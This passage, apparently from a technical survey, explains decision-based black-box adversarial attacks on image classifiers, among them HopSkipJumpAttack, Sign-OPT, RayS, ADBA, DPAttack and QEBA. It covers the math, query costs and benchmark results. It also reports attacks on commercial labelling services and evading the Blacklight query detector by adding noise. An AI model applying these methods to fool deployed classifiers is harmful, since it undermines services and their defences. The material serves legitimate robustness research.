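For the cat photograph and a perturbation of length 10 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), such a probe changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00004 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A service that accepts only whole-number pixel values would therefore receive practically the same image every time. When Li and colleagues attacked online services, they rounded each probe themselves and averaged the changes left after rounding. This approach also requires much longer probes.

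Longer probes seem to do little harm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried lengths from $D/d$ up to $D$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, loosening the binary search in proportion, and the results barely changed. The length they settled on for CIFAR-10 was about $0.55\,D$. This suggests that the boundaries of these networks are close to flat on average over random directions, since a strong bend would put nearly all such long probes on the same side. Chen and colleagues tested lengths from a hundredth to a hundred times their default on a CIFAR-10 network and got the best average alignment with the default. (The appendix that reports this test defines the default as ten times the length given in the main text.)

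### Correcting for uneven answers

Even with well-chosen probes, one answer can be much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 probes get a yes, the plain average consists mostly of the 90 yes directions, which carry little information individually. Chen's group corrects for this by subtracting the average answer $\bar{\phi}$ before weighting:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi}\right)u_b .$$

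With 90 yeses and 10 noes, $\bar{\phi}$ is 0.8, so each yes gets a weight of 0.2 and each no a weight of −1.8. Each no, the rarer answer, now counts nine times as much as each yes.

On a flat boundary, we can calculate how much the correction helps. If the gap to the boundary equals the typical distance a probe moves along the normal, the plain average has 61% of the alignment it would have exactly on the boundary, and the corrected average has 83%. If the gap is twice as large, the plain average has 14% and the corrected average has 45%.

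Theorem 3 in Chen and colleagues' paper gives a guarantee for boundaries of any shape. Let $p$ be the probability of a yes and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single weighted probe, which is close to 1. The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by less than $1-\rho$, where

$$\rho = \frac{2}{\sigma^2(B-1)}\left(2B\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - 1\right) - \frac{2B-1}{(B-1)^2} .$$

With 100 probes, this guarantees an improvement when $p$ is above about 60% or below 40%. When $p$ is 90%, it guarantees that the variance falls by at least 61%. The formula here follows the proof. The printed theorem has the square of the average answer in place of $(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$. That cannot be right, because it would make the variance negative whenever nearly all answers agreed.

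### What the other two theorems guarantee

Theorems 1 and 2 concern the score difference $S$ whose sign the attacker sees, and both assume that its gradient $\nabla S$ changes no faster than a fixed rate $L$. Theorem 2 says that if $x_t$ lies exactly on the boundary, the expected value of the average satisfies

$$\cos\angle\left(\mathbb{E}[\tilde{g}],\, \nabla S(x_t)\right) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2^2} .$$

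As the probes get shorter, the expected direction approaches the true normal. The theorem covers only systematic error, the error that would remain after infinitely many probes. With 100 probes, random error is far larger, so the alignment is 0.021 rather than close to 1.

The bound is also very conservative. Let $R = \|\nabla S\|_2/L$. The boundary's radius of curvature at $x_t$ is at least $R$. With $\delta = D/d$, the right-hand side becomes $1 - \tfrac{9}{8}(D/R)^2$, which guarantees nothing unless $R$ is greater than about $1.06\,D$. But over the length of one probe on the cat photograph, even a boundary with a radius of only $D$ would deviate from its tangent plane by about 0.1% of the distance that the probe typically moves along the normal. The real systematic error should therefore be tiny.

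Theorem 1 is about convergence, and it assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient at every step. It also requires $S$ to be twice differentiable, with a gradient on the boundary that never shrinks below some fixed positive length. If the attacker takes steps of $\|x_t - x^\star\|_2\,t^{-q}$ with $\tfrac{1}{2} < q < 1$, the alignment $c_t$ of the perturbation satisfies

$$0 \le 1 - c_t \le C\,t^{\,q-1}$$

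for some constant $C$. The perturbation thus ends up perpendicular to the boundary, at what mathematicians call a stationary point. The nearest adversarial input is a stationary point, but so is every local minimum. In the earlier example of a region with two flat sides, at distances of $r$ and $3r$, the theorem would be satisfied at either.

The theorem does not apply directly to the attack, which uses estimated gradients and takes steps corresponding to $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, just outside the range the theorem allows. The proof also has a gap. It shows that a certain series has a finite sum and concludes that the terms shrink faster than $1/t$, which need not be true unless the terms decrease steadily. The argument shows that the bound holds at infinitely many iterations, but not necessarily at every one.

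The choice of step therefore rests mainly on experiment. On a CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues found that steps of $\|x_t - x^\star\|_2/\sqrt{t}$ worked better than steps of fixed length, and slightly better than steps that shrank as $1/t$ or stayed in proportion to the distance. Trying a grid of step lengths at every iteration eventually converged about as fast but used more queries early on. Smoothness doesn't seem essential in practice either, since the attack also worked on a random forest, which is built from decision trees and has no gradient.

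### How it compares with the Boundary Attack

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 correctly classified test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and on 100 images from ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They also tested the Opt attack, which searches over directions. For untargeted attacks, they blended each image with random noise until the network misclassified it. For targeted attacks, they picked a random wrong label and started every attack from the same image with that label. They allowed up to 25,000 queries per image. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbation for some of the networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

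| Network and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
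| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

On ImageNet, an L2 size of 0.84 means that each pixel value typically changes by about half a unit on the scale of 0 to 255, and the targeted result of 11.0 means a change of about 7 units. HopSkipJumpAttack also did better than the Boundary Attack for L-infinity, with a median of 0.007 against 0.030 after 20,000 queries in the untargeted ImageNet test. That comparison is less fair, because the Boundary Attack was designed only for L2.

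### Why the measured gap is so large

In the untargeted ImageNet test, the Boundary Attack's perturbation was 14 times as long as HopSkipJumpAttack's after 5,000 queries and about three times as long after 20,000. The flat-boundary calculation predicts only about a 25% difference between averaging and keeping improvements.

Part of the explanation is that perturbations shrink much faster on a real network than on a flat boundary. Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation shrank nearly twelvefold, whereas on a flat boundary it would shrink by a factor of at most 4.5. The attack may be reaching other parts of the boundary, closer to the photograph, as it proceeds. When perturbations shrink this quickly, an attack that needs somewhat more queries to reach a given distance will have a much larger perturbation at the same query count.

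Comparing query counts is therefore more informative. After 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's perturbation was still slightly larger than HopSkipJumpAttack's after 5,000, so the Boundary Attack needed more than four times as many queries to match it. On a flat boundary, it would need about 1.6 times as many if returning to the boundary took no queries, and up to about 3.5 times as many if those queries are counted for both attacks. The measured ratio is somewhat above this range.

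Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the Boundary Attack's step sizes. Its median perturbation shrank by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, which suggests that it was barely moving. On a flat boundary, at an alignment of 0.01, Foolbox's initial sideways steps of 1% of the distance achieve only about 7% of the best possible progress. Brunner and colleagues found that the attack's tuning is unreliable this early.

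HopSkipJumpAttack avoids the problem by setting the lengths of its probes and steps separately, so the attacker can learn from tiny probes and then move a long way. In the Boundary Attack, each random move is both the probe and the step, so a move that is too short makes little progress.

If slow tuning is the main cause, the gap should narrow in long runs, and on small images it does. On MNIST, the two attacks performed almost equally after 20,000 queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran both on 500 MNIST images and found that the Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about a quarter shorter, although it used 27,560 queries to HopSkipJumpAttack's 12,844. The table is therefore good evidence that HopSkipJumpAttack is better on a limited query budget, but much weaker evidence that learning from failures explains its advantage, because the attacks also differ in how they choose their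 steps.

### How it compares with white-box attacks

On CIFAR-10, the targeted Carlini and Wagner attack, which is white-box, needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.33. Chen and colleagues report that targeted HopSkipJumpAttack reached a comparable size after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. They compare their median with the white-box attack's average, which makes HopSkipJumpAttack look better by comparison if a few difficult images raise that average.

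On ImageNet, only the untargeted version of HopSkipJumpAttack, which has an easier task, matched the targeted Carlini and Wagner attack's median perturbation size of 0.96, and it took 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The targeted version's median was still 11.0 after 20,000 queries, more than eleven times as large, and did not catch up within 25,000. Chen's group suggests that starting from an arbitrary photograph of the target class may trap the attack in a bad local minimum. But the medians were still falling when the query budget ran out, so lack of queries is at least part of the reason.

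Li and colleagues independently repeated the targeted ImageNet attack on 50 pairs of images and a smaller network, ResNet-18. They counted a run as successful once the mean squared change per pixel value was below 0.001, an L2 size of about 12.3. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 16% of the pairs after 5,000 queries, 50% after 10,000 and 84% after 20,000. This is somewhat better than the original result, where half the images were still above 11.0 after 20,000 queries, but broadly consistent with it.

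Researchers still use the attack as a standard test, sometimes with very few queries. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, ran it for 8 iterations with 20 probes each. Whether that is enough depends on the number of input features. On a flat boundary, 20 probes give an alignment of about 0.45 for an input with 50 features, but only 0.009 for the cat photograph.

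## Searching over directions: turning yes-or-no answers into a distance

An attacker can search over directions in which to perturb the original image, instead of moving a point along the boundary. For any direction, yes-or-no queries can measure how far away the decision changes. The attacker has to find the direction with the shortest distance, which is $r$.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, built the Opt attack on this idea. For a direction $\theta$, the distance is

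$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \phi\!\left(x^\star + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) = 1\right\},$$

or infinity if the direction never reaches the adversarial region. The model's answer jumps between two values and has no slope, but $g$ usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The attacker can therefore apply any method that minimises a continuous function from its values alone. The model itself doesn't need gradients, and the attack also worked on gradient-boosted decision trees.

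### What one distance costs

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the horizontal line at height 2. Suppose the attacker knows that (4, 3), which is 5 away from the original, is adversarial, and wants to find the distance to the boundary in that direction.

| Query | Distance tested | Point | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | (2.00, 1.50) | no | 2.50 to 5.00 |
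| 2 | 3.75 | (3.00, 2.25) | yes | 2.50 to 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.13 | (2.50, 1.88) | no | 3.13 to 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.44 | (2.75, 2.06) | yes | 3.13 to 3.44 |
| 5 | 3.28 | (2.63, 1.97) | no | 3.28 to 3.44 |

The true distance is 3.33, and five more queries would locate it to within 0.005. This assumes that the decision changes only once along the ray. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) notes that in general the attacker first has to step along the ray in small increments.

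Opt uses these distances to estimate a gradient. The attacker tilts $\theta$ slightly by a random vector $u$, measures the distance again and computes

$$\frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u,$$

where $\beta$ is a small number. Moving $\theta$ against this estimate turns it towards $u$ if the tilt shortened the distance and away from $u$ if it lengthened it.

The two distances must be measured very precisely because the difference between them is tiny. For the cat photograph, with a flat boundary and an alignment of 0.1, a random tilt of 0.01 radians typically changes the distance by 0.026%. Measuring that change to within a tenth of its size requires locating each crossing to about one part in 39,000, which takes about 16 queries per search.

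### One query for each tilt

Sign-OPT needs only one query per tilt because it ignores how much the distance changed. The attacker tests the tilted direction at the old distance $g(\theta)$. A yes means that the new direction reaches the boundary sooner, and a no means that it does not. The flat-boundary model of random tilts used the same comparison, but there the attacker discarded every no. In Sign-OPT, the attacker combines all the answers and updates the direction by

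$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\beta u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\,u_q .$$

$Q$ is typically 200. The attacker picks the step length $\eta$ by trying several, then measures the new distance by binary search. The averaging is the same as in HopSkipJumpAttack, but every probe here lies at the same distance from the original, so the attacker uses no queries to test moves directly toward or away from it.

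On a flat boundary, using only the signs gives 64% of the progress that exact sizes would. If finding an exact size takes 16 queries, each Sign-OPT query makes as much progress as about ten Opt queries, or somewhat fewer if Opt starts its searches from a narrow interval. Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, which fits this estimate. They also tried computing the shortest vector consistent with all the answers, which was about as efficient as the plain sum.

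In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) later ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of six networks. They counted an attack as successful if the L-infinity size fell to 0.05 (about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255) within 10,000 queries. Opt succeeded on 9% to 25% of the images, depending on the network, and Sign-OPT on 18% to 43%.

The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT assumes that the gradient of $g$ has bounded length and changes at a limited rate, and that the errors in its estimate are symmetric with a single peak. After $T$ steps,

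$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(\theta)\| = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T} + \frac{d}{\sqrt Q}\right).$$

More steps shrink only the first term. The second term is small only if $Q$ is large compared with $d^2$, which is about $2 \times 10^{10}$ for the cat photograph. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why 200 probes per step are enough in practice.

### Measuring only the promising directions

Prior-OPT, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses Opt's exact measurements again, but only for a few promising directions. It gets these directions from a substitute model. The attacker finds the distance to the substitute's boundary along $\theta$, which takes no queries to the target. The attacker then holds that distance fixed and computes the gradient, with respect to the direction, of the original label's lead over the best other label. If a turn increases the lead, the substitute's boundary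 has moved further out, so this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the substitute's distance function.

The attacker makes the substitute directions $p_1, \dots, p_s$ and a set of random directions perpendicular to one another, for a total of $q$. The random ones get one query each, and their signed sum, rescaled to length 1, is $\bar v$. Binary searches then measure the slope along each $p_i$ and along $\bar v$:

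$$v^* = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \frac{g(\theta+\beta p_i)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,p_i + \frac{g(\theta+\beta \bar v)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,\bar v, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta v^* .$$

Random directions are all about equally informative, so weighting them equally does little harm. A substitute direction may be excellent or useless, so the attacker needs the slope along it to know how much to trust it. Ma and colleagues also tested Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries and gives substitute directions the same weight as random ones. With 200 directions on a 32 × 32 image, one substitute direction improves the gradient estimate only if its alignment with the true gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.61. A better-aligned direction doesn't help because it counts as only one of the 200.

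For Prior-OPT, the guarantee concerns the accuracy of a single estimate. Let $c$ be the alignment of $v^*$ with the true gradient, and $A$ the sum of the squared alignments of the substitute directions. If the measured slopes are exact,

$$\mathbb{E}[c^2] = A + \frac{1-A}{d-s}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-s-1)\right).$$

For the cat photograph, 200 random directions give a typical alignment of 0.029. Replacing one of them with a substitute direction of alignment 0.1 raises this to 0.104, which would otherwise take about 2,600 random directions.

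### Adding momentum

The attacks so far discard each gradient estimate after one step. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* introduces ARS-OPT, which also keeps a running record $m$ of past estimates. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard way to speed up gradient descent. Each iteration mixes the current direction with the record, estimates the gradient at the mixture $\tilde\theta$, and updates both:

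$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha m, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \frac{g_1}{\hat L}, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\,g_2 .$$

Here $\hat L$ is an upper estimate of how fast the gradient changes, and $\zeta$ depends on how accurate the gradient estimates are. The weight $\alpha$ solves $\alpha^2 = \zeta\gamma(1-\alpha)$, where $\gamma$ is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ after each iteration.

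The first estimate, $g_1$, is the slope measured along the signed sum of random directions, multiplied by that direction. With 200 directions on the cat photograph, $g_1$ averages about 1/1,180 of the true gradient, because the random directions miss nearly all of it. The second estimate, $g_2$, is $g_1$ scaled up to correct for this, by a factor of about 1,180 in this example, so it is correct on average even though any single estimate is mostly error. PARS-OPT adds the slopes along substitute directions to both estimates.

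For an idealised version of the attack and a smooth, convex distance function, the expected gap to the shortest distance shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. But the distance function is not convex even when the boundary is flat. In the two-dimensional example, the directions (0, 1) and (4, 5) have distances of 2 and 2.56. Convexity would require the direction halfway between them, (2, 3), to have a distance of at most 2.28, but its distance is 2.40. The bound is also weak in early iterations. With 200 directions per iteration on the cat photograph, it does not guarantee that the initial gap has halved until at least 2,400 iterations, or roughly half a million queries.

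The experiments used at most 20,000 queries. The table gives the mean L2 size for 1,000 ImageNet images and the network Inception-v4.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Prior-OPT, one substitute | 18.1 | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 |
| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 13.4 | 3.1 | 21.4 | 18.0 |
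| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| PARS-OPT, one substitute | 14.0 | 3.8 | 19.9 | 13.7 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.9 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 12.3 |

In untargeted attacks, using one substitute model cuts the perturbation by more than half, while momentum makes little difference. In long targeted attacks, Prior-OPT falls behind Sign-OPT, so better individual estimates don't guarantee a better final result. Momentum helps in these attacks, and the paper suggests that it lowers the risk of getting stuck in a local minimum.

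The benefit also varies with the models. When Ma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer using only ResNet-50, a different type of network, as the substitute, Prior-OPT's perturbation after 10,000 queries was 5.2, larger than Sign-OPT's 4.6. On Swin, another transformer, momentum alone reduced the untargeted perturbation from 9.9 to 7.2.

Restricting the random directions to a 9,408-dimensional subspace had a larger effect than momentum. It reduced ARS-OPT's untargeted perturbation after 10,000 queries on Inception-v4 from 9.3 to 3.9.

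### Searching over sign patterns

When the boundary is flat, the best L-infinity perturbation changes every coordinate by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find the signs. RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020 for untargeted L-infinity attacks, therefore considers only directions in which each coordinate is +1 or −1.

The attacker starts with a direction whose coordinates are all +1 and measures the distance to the boundary along it. The attacker then splits the list of coordinates into two halves, flips all the signs in one half, and keeps the flip only if the distance gets shorter. After trying both halves, the attacker moves on to quarters, then eighths, and so on. The flips are not random, but as in the Boundary Attack, the attacker learns no direction from a failed attempt.

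On a flat boundary with unit normal $n$, the sign pattern $s$ reaches the boundary at an L-infinity distance of $r/\sum_i s_i n_i$. Flipping the signs in a block shortens this distance exactly when the block's terms $s_i n_i$ add up to a negative number. If the coordinates of the normal all have the same magnitude and their signs are unrelated, then once the attacker has tried every block of length $\ell$, the distance is about $1.25\sqrt{\ell}$ times the shortest possible. For the cat photograph, 11 rounds of splitting take about 4,100 flips and bring this factor down to 11. For a random pattern that points toward the boundary, the factor is typically several hundred. The attack can do better when neighbouring pixels tend to need the same sign.

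Wang and colleagues found that RayS succeeded on at least 98.8% of images on every network within 10,000 queries, while Sign-OPT succeeded on 22.5% on ResNet-50. This gap may exaggerate RayS's advantage. In the same test, HopSkipJumpAttack reduced the perturbation to a size of 0.05 on only 12.7% of the ResNet-50 images, whereas Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had reported a median size of 0.007 for that attack after 20,000 queries on another ResNet-50. The larger budget and different network weights may explain some of the discrepancy, but the older attacks may also have been run with poor settings.

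### Comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS spends about 10 queries on a binary search that locates the boundary to within 0.001. Wang and colleagues' attack, ADBA, avoids most of this precision by comparing two candidates directly. It uses the same blocks as RayS, and each candidate flips one of two neighbouring blocks in the current best pattern. The attacker tests both at the current best distance and proceeds as follows:

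- If both get a no, keep the old pattern.
- If only one gets a yes, switch to it.
- If both get a yes, test them again at a shorter distance, and adjust that distance until only one succeeds or the remaining interval is below 0.002.

The recorded distance never increases, but the direction can get worse. The old pattern's true distance may be well below the recorded distance, which is all a new pattern has to match. Wang and colleagues decided that checking for this would take too many queries.

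A refined version, ADBA-md, chooses the next distance so that each candidate has an even chance of a yes. If the two answers are independent, they differ half the time, so the attacker needs two rounds on average, or four queries. ADBA-md estimates this chance from a curve fitted to measured distances, which puts the first such test at about 73% of the current distance instead of half. In the experiments, an iteration took 3.4 to 3.9 queries, partly because many comparisons end after two noes.

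With a limit of 10,000 queries, ADBA-md used on average 42% to 65% as many queries as RayS, depending on the network. Its success rate was at least as high as RayS's on all six networks, and both attacks reached 100% on VGG-19. Within 1,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

### Sign flipping as an estimate of the gradient's sign

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* interprets these sign searches as approximations to FGSM, the white-box attack that moves every pixel value according to the sign of the gradient. The match is exact when the boundary is flat, because the best sign pattern then consists of the signs of the boundary's normal vector.

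The paper's first theorem concerns sign patterns drawn independently. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of $m$ patterns has an alignment of at least $\zeta$ with the gradient if

$$m \ge -(\ln\delta)\,e^{Cd\zeta^2}$$

for some constant $C \ge 1$. For a 32 × 32 colour image, an even chance of reaching an alignment of 0.1 takes about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ patterns if $C = 1$. This number is sufficient but not necessary, and the normal approximation gives about 46 million. The paper applies the theorem to a simple form of RayS that flips one coordinate at a time, but that attack keeps its improvements. On a flat boundary, it would get every sign right after testing each of the 3,072 coordinates once.

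A second theorem covers RayS with blocks. It assumes that no gradient component exceeds $G_{\max}$, and bounds the agreement between the final pattern $\hat d$ and the gradient's signs:

$$\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \mathcal L)\cdot \hat d \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal L\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1-\varpi).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's loss and $\varpi$ is the accumulated error from choosing the wrong blocks. Even with no such error, the guarantee is weak when a few components are much larger than the rest. If the average component is 1% as large as the largest, the guaranteed share of correct signs is only 50.5%.

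### Choosing a start without queries

DPAttack, from the same paper, replaces the uniform starting pattern of RayS and ADBA. The attacker divides the image into small square blocks, splits each into spatial frequencies, and measures how strongly each frequency varies across the blocks. The attacker then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the signs of its values as the starting pattern. On ResNet-50, this pattern's median L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for ordinary Gaussian noise.

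The stated reason is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. The evidence is mixed. For brightness, which matters more than colour, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for ResNet-50.

A theorem shows that the starting pattern has positive expected alignment with the gradient's signs if the noise is positively correlated with a stand-in for the gradient. The attacker can't arrange this correlation without information about the model. Each noise pattern is as likely as the same pattern with all its signs reversed, so the noise's expected alignment with any fixed pattern is zero. A more plausible explanation for the short distances is that noise at sensitive frequencies has larger alignments, both positive and negative, and the attacker can discard a bad draw with a few queries.

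From this start, DPAttack compares pairs of flips much as ADBA does, with two changes. It never splits a run of identical signs in the starting pattern. With 8 × 8 blocks, this leaves about 11,000 units to flip instead of 150,528. It also keeps a candidate that succeeded alone and compares it with later ones.

The paper proves that keeping these runs together gives, on average, at least as many correct signs as RayS's fixed splits after any number of queries. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks and that the starting direction is slightly aligned with them. But the paper also finds that in convolutional networks, the largest 2% of gradient components change sign at almost every pixel. Flipping a whole run cannot match signs that alternate within it, so the theorem's assumptions are doubtful for the components that matter most.

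DPAttack's measured advantage over ADBA is largest when few queries are allowed. The table gives success rates against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, again with a limit of 0.05.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

These figures include about 15 queries to choose the block size for each image. When the block size was fixed in advance, DPAttack succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries, before the search could have contributed much. Most of its early lead therefore comes from sampling a better distribution of noise rather than from retained progress.

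DPAttack's lead over ADBA nearly disappears on ImageNet networks trained to resist attack, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45%. On four commercial image-labelling services, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with about 20 queries per image, compared with 33% to 83% for ADBA.

The paper also tested Blacklight, a defence that fingerprints incoming queries and flags a sender when too many fingerprints match. Blacklight flagged about 77% of DPAttack's runs, but none once the attacker added random noise to each query. It flagged every ADBA run, but those runs didn't use added noise, so the test doesn't show that DPAttack's search is any harder to detect.

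## Better proposals: fewer dimensions, substitute models and learned step shapes

On a flat boundary, the number of queries an attacker needs is proportional to the number of dimensions searched. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack search all 150,528 dimensions of the cat photograph and treat every direction as equally promising. But an attacker usually knows something about which changes are likely to work. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to influence a network in similar ways, and networks trained on the same task often share weaknesses.

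### Searching fewer dimensions

QEBA, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes only one thing in HopSkipJumpAttack. The attacker draws probes from a chosen subspace with $m$ dimensions instead of from the whole $d$-dimensional space. For the cat photograph, the attacker can draw a random 56 × 56 colour pattern, which has 9,408 values, and enlarge it smoothly to 224 × 224.

Let $\rho$ be the length of the part of the unit boundary normal that lies inside the subspace. If the attacker sends $B$ very short probes at right angles to one another, the expected alignment between the estimated direction and the normal is

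$$k\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{m}},$$

where $k$ lies between $2/\pi$ and 1, and is about 0.80 in high dimensions.

A random subspace brings no gain. It captures only $\rho = \sqrt{m/d}$ of the normal, so the formula reduces to $k\sqrt{B/d}$, the same as for the whole space. A smooth subspace does better because the gradient varies smoothly enough across an image for some of it to survive. Li and colleagues measured $\rho = 0.5$ in a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, where a random one would have $\rho = 0.25$. With 100 probes, the formula then gives an alignment of 0.041, twice the 0.021 for the whole space. Without the subspace, that would take four times as many probes. (Li and colleagues put the alignment at about 0.06, but their formula allows at most 0.052.)

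Restricting the search to the subspace lengthens the best perturbation from $r$ to $r/\rho$. This is $2r$ for the smooth subspace and, by the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law, $4r$ for a random one of the same size. To account for both the gain and the longer perturbation, we can replace $d$ with $m$ and multiply $c^2$ by $\rho^2$ in the flat-boundary formula for random tilts.

| Dimensions searched | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 200,000 queries |
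|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 | $8.7r$ | $4.4r$ | $1.6r$ |
| Random 9,408 | $9.1r$ | $5.3r$ | $4.0r$ |
| Smooth 9,408, with $\rho = 0.5$ | $4.5r$ | $2.6r$ | $2.0r$ |

The attacker does better in the smooth subspace than in the full space until about 106,000 queries, after which the full space is better. After 5,000 queries, the result in the smooth subspace is slightly below $4.7r$, the counting argument's limit for any attacker who knows nothing about the normal.

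Li and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller reduction in queries than the fourfold one in the formula. In the targeted ImageNet test, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 16% of pairs after 5,000 queries and 50% after 10,000, while QEBA with smoothly enlarged patterns succeeded on 40% and 74%. With a stricter limit on the L2 size (3.9 instead of 12.3), QEBA needed roughly half as many queries for a similar success rate, succeeding on 32% of pairs after 10,000 queries, compared with 28% for HopSkipJumpAttack after 20,000.

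They also tried a subspace of low spatial frequencies, which did about equally well, and one based on gradients from five substitute networks. To build the gradient-based subspace, they computed gradients for 280,000 images and kept the 9,408 directions along which the gradients varied most. It did no better than the other two. They suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few to find the best directions among 150,528 dimensions.

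### Biasing the Boundary Attack's random steps

The attacker can also favour some directions without excluding the rest. The Biased Boundary Attack by Brunner and colleagues keeps the Boundary Attack's rule for accepting proposals and changes the random noise behind the sideways step. It combines three biases:

- The attacker draws Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, instead of an independent value for every pixel.
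- The attacker multiplies the noise at each pixel by the current difference from the original. Pixels that already match the original therefore stay almost unchanged.
- The attacker computes a gradient on a substitute model, removes the part that points along the line to the original, and mixes the rest into the noise.

If $\eta$ is the random direction and $g$ the substitute's direction, both of length 1, the mixture is

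$$(1-w)\,\eta + w\,g .$$

Brunner and colleagues found that a weight $w$ of up to 0.5 generally worked well. With such a weight, a poor substitute model slows the attack but doesn't stop it, because every proposal still contains random noise and the attack still uses the target model's answer to accept or reject it.

In their ImageNet test, the Boundary Attack had a success rate of 33% after 15,000 queries. Perlin noise alone raised this to 57%, the mask alone to 44% and the substitute alone to 38%. Perlin noise and the mask together raised it to 80%, and adding the substitute brought it to 85%. The substitute was a weak guide to the target, since a white-box attack on it fooled the target on only 9% of images.

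The flat-boundary model offers another possible reason why the substitute helped so little. If the substitute's gradient always points the same way, the attacker soon tilts the perturbation as far towards it as is useful, and tilting it further worsens the alignment. The substitute can keep helping only if its gradient changes as the attack moves along a curved boundary. Later attacks such as Prior-OPT measure how useful the substitute's direction is at each step instead of giving it a fixed weight.

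Better noise also helps an attacker who doesn't build on earlier successes. Brunner and colleagues tried random guessing on 64 × 64 pixel images, drawing directions independently and shortening the noise whenever a guess succeeded. After 1,000 queries per image against five models built to resist attack, the median L2 size was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. The Perlin result was enough for a top-ten place in the untargeted track of a 2018 competition. The odds of $10^{-330}$ and similar figures for independent sampling therefore apply only to noise with no preferred direction, and a better distribution improves them greatly.

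### Using the shape of the boundary

Geometry offers a better way to use HopSkipJumpAttack's poor estimate of the normal than one long step along it.

In the two-dimensional example, the original is at (0, 0), the current boundary point is at (2.67, 2), and the boundary point nearest the original is at (0, 2). The lines from the nearest point to the other two meet at a right angle, so all three points lie on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point. An attacker who searches along that circle will find the nearest point without knowing beforehand where it is.

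*CGBA* (2023) uses this idea. The attacker estimates the normal from random probes, then searches a semicircle in the plane that contains the current perturbation and the estimated normal. If the current perturbation has length $D$, a point on the semicircle at angle $\psi$ to it lies at distance $D\cos\psi$ from the original, so no point on the semicircle is further from the original than the current one. One end of the semicircle is adversarial and the other is the original, so it must cross the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

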